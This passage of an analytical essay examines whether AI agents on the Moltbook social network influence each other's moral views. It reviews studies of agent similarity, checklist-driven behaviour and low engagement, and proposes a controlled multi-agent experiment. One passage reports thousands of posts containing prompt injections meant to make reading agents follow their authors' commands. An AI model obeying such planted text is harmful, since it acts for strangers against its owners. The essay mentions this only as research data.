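The fall in similarity after a popular post was also not compared with the change after an ordinary post. If similarity declines over time for every agent, it will be lower after almost any post. The forum's content was also changing fast. In that first month, 57% of all posts were automated commands for creating or trading a token called mbc-20, and on February 9 the share reached 96%. An agent that had its most popular post before that day and then started posting these commands would seem to have abandoned its persona.

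*The Moltbook Files* (2026) offers another explanation, which combines training with votes. Developers train models to be agreeable, so agents without strong instructions write agreeable posts. These attract upvotes, and agents shift further toward seeking approval. Li and colleagues found that agents didn't move toward their own most popular posts, which is some evidence against the last step.

### Why Moltbook is a weak test of influence

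The finding of no influence is also limited, because the agents hardly conversed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days and found that 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. In 86% of discussions, no reply received a reply, and 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post. If one agent argues that another's view of kind lies is mistaken, and the other never comes back to read the argument, its unchanged view isn't evidence that AIs resist arguments.

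The agents may also lack memory, and an agent that forgets a discussion half an hour later is unlikely to be changed by it. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no lasting memory between sessions, while Li and colleagues list memory among the features that set Moltbook apart from earlier platforms. Owners configure their own agents, so each description may be true of some agents.

Agents on Moltbook may also behave alike because they follow the same instructions, rather than because of training or peer influence. Most run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. By default, these agents fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to these instructions in 40 days. Limits on posting changed behavior at once, and a redesign in March halved the number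 of daily posts. Mild advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. A researcher who saw thousands of agents change together might mistake the effect of downloading the same file for social influence.

Another limitation is that the similarity measure responds to topic, length and style, so a post that defends kind lies may score as very similar to one that condemns them. B could reverse A's moral view without Li and colleagues detecting any change. Their test of commenting also measured only later posts, although the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote about 20 comments for every post.

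### Moltbook since February

On March 10, 2026, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, whose team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site is still running. The October version of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

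Much of this activity is a poor source of moral views. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, classifies 64% of posts as related to cryptocurrency. It also contains 9,247 posts with prompt injections, text meant to make any agent that reads it follow the author's commands. If these worked, they would influence agents without involving reflection.

Later data do contain signs of convergence. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June and focused on about 30,000 agents that posted regularly. Over the weeks, each agent's output became less varied, and agents became slightly more similar to one another. Li and colleagues had found no such convergence in February after the first few days. The later study had months of data and looked only at regular participants, so it could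 detect a slow change that the earlier one would miss.

The agents could have become more alike because they ran on similar models or followed the same checklist, not because they influenced one another. Lai and colleagues found that in communities with more unusual agents, the other agents' output was also more varied. The unusual agents may have influenced the others, or they may have been drawn to communities that were already varied.

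Human owners also make it harder to tell why an agent's views change. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that the owners of the most original agents tended to supply distinctive material and revise it when the output became repetitive. If such an agent changes its view of kind lies, the cause may be a new paragraph from its owner.

### What a long-running test of moral views would need

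A test that could separate influence from shared training would start by asking each agent for its moral views several times before it met any others. This would show how much its answers vary by chance and whether it holds the view it was assigned. It would be better still to use agents that already differ, because they run on different models or have considered different cases first, than to assign views. Researchers could then sort these agents into groups with different average views.

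Agents would then need to reflect under three conditions for the same length of time.

| Condition | What A reads between answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | Only its own earlier answers and notes |
| Recorded | Messages from an earlier discussion, which can't respond to A |
| Live | Messages from agents that are also reading A's |

If A ends up in the same place alone as in a live group, its own way of reflecting accounts for the result. If A's endpoint differs between the alone and recorded conditions, other agents' messages matter. If it differs between the recorded and live conditions, feedback matters, contrary to the one-agent assumption. For a fair comparison, the recording should come from a group like A's own, with A taking the place of one of its members.

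Some groups should mix models. Suppose copies of one model settle at 70 on the kind lie when they reflect alone, and copies of another settle at 30. A group of only the first model would end at 70 whether or not its members influenced one another. In an evenly mixed group, agents that follow their training would stay at 70 and 30, while agents that average their views would end near 50. The group's average is 50 either way, so researchers would have to track individual agents.

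The agents should privately give the lie a numerical rating, and do the same for related cases such as the hidden diagnosis. Measuring how similar their writing is would not be enough. Researchers would also have to keep the models, instructions and memory systems unchanged throughout and record everything each agent read, including messages it never answered. On Moltbook, the instructions changed within weeks, and a record of comments doesn't show what else an agent saw.

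Researchers would learn more from many small groups than from one large one. Agents in a single forum can all react to the same popular post, so a hundred thousand of them may count as only one observation. With 30 separate groups of six, researchers could see whether groups that started out similar ended up with similar views.

The test would have to continue until the groups' averages stopped moving, since a pull of 2% per round is hard to detect at first. Partway through, researchers could add to some randomly chosen groups an agent that firmly holds the opposite view, then remove it after a while. If a group's view of the kind lie shifts and later returns to where it was, the agent's influence was temporary. If the view stays where it was when the agent left, long after the agent's messages are gone from the others' context and notes, then the interaction has changed where their reflection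 ends up.
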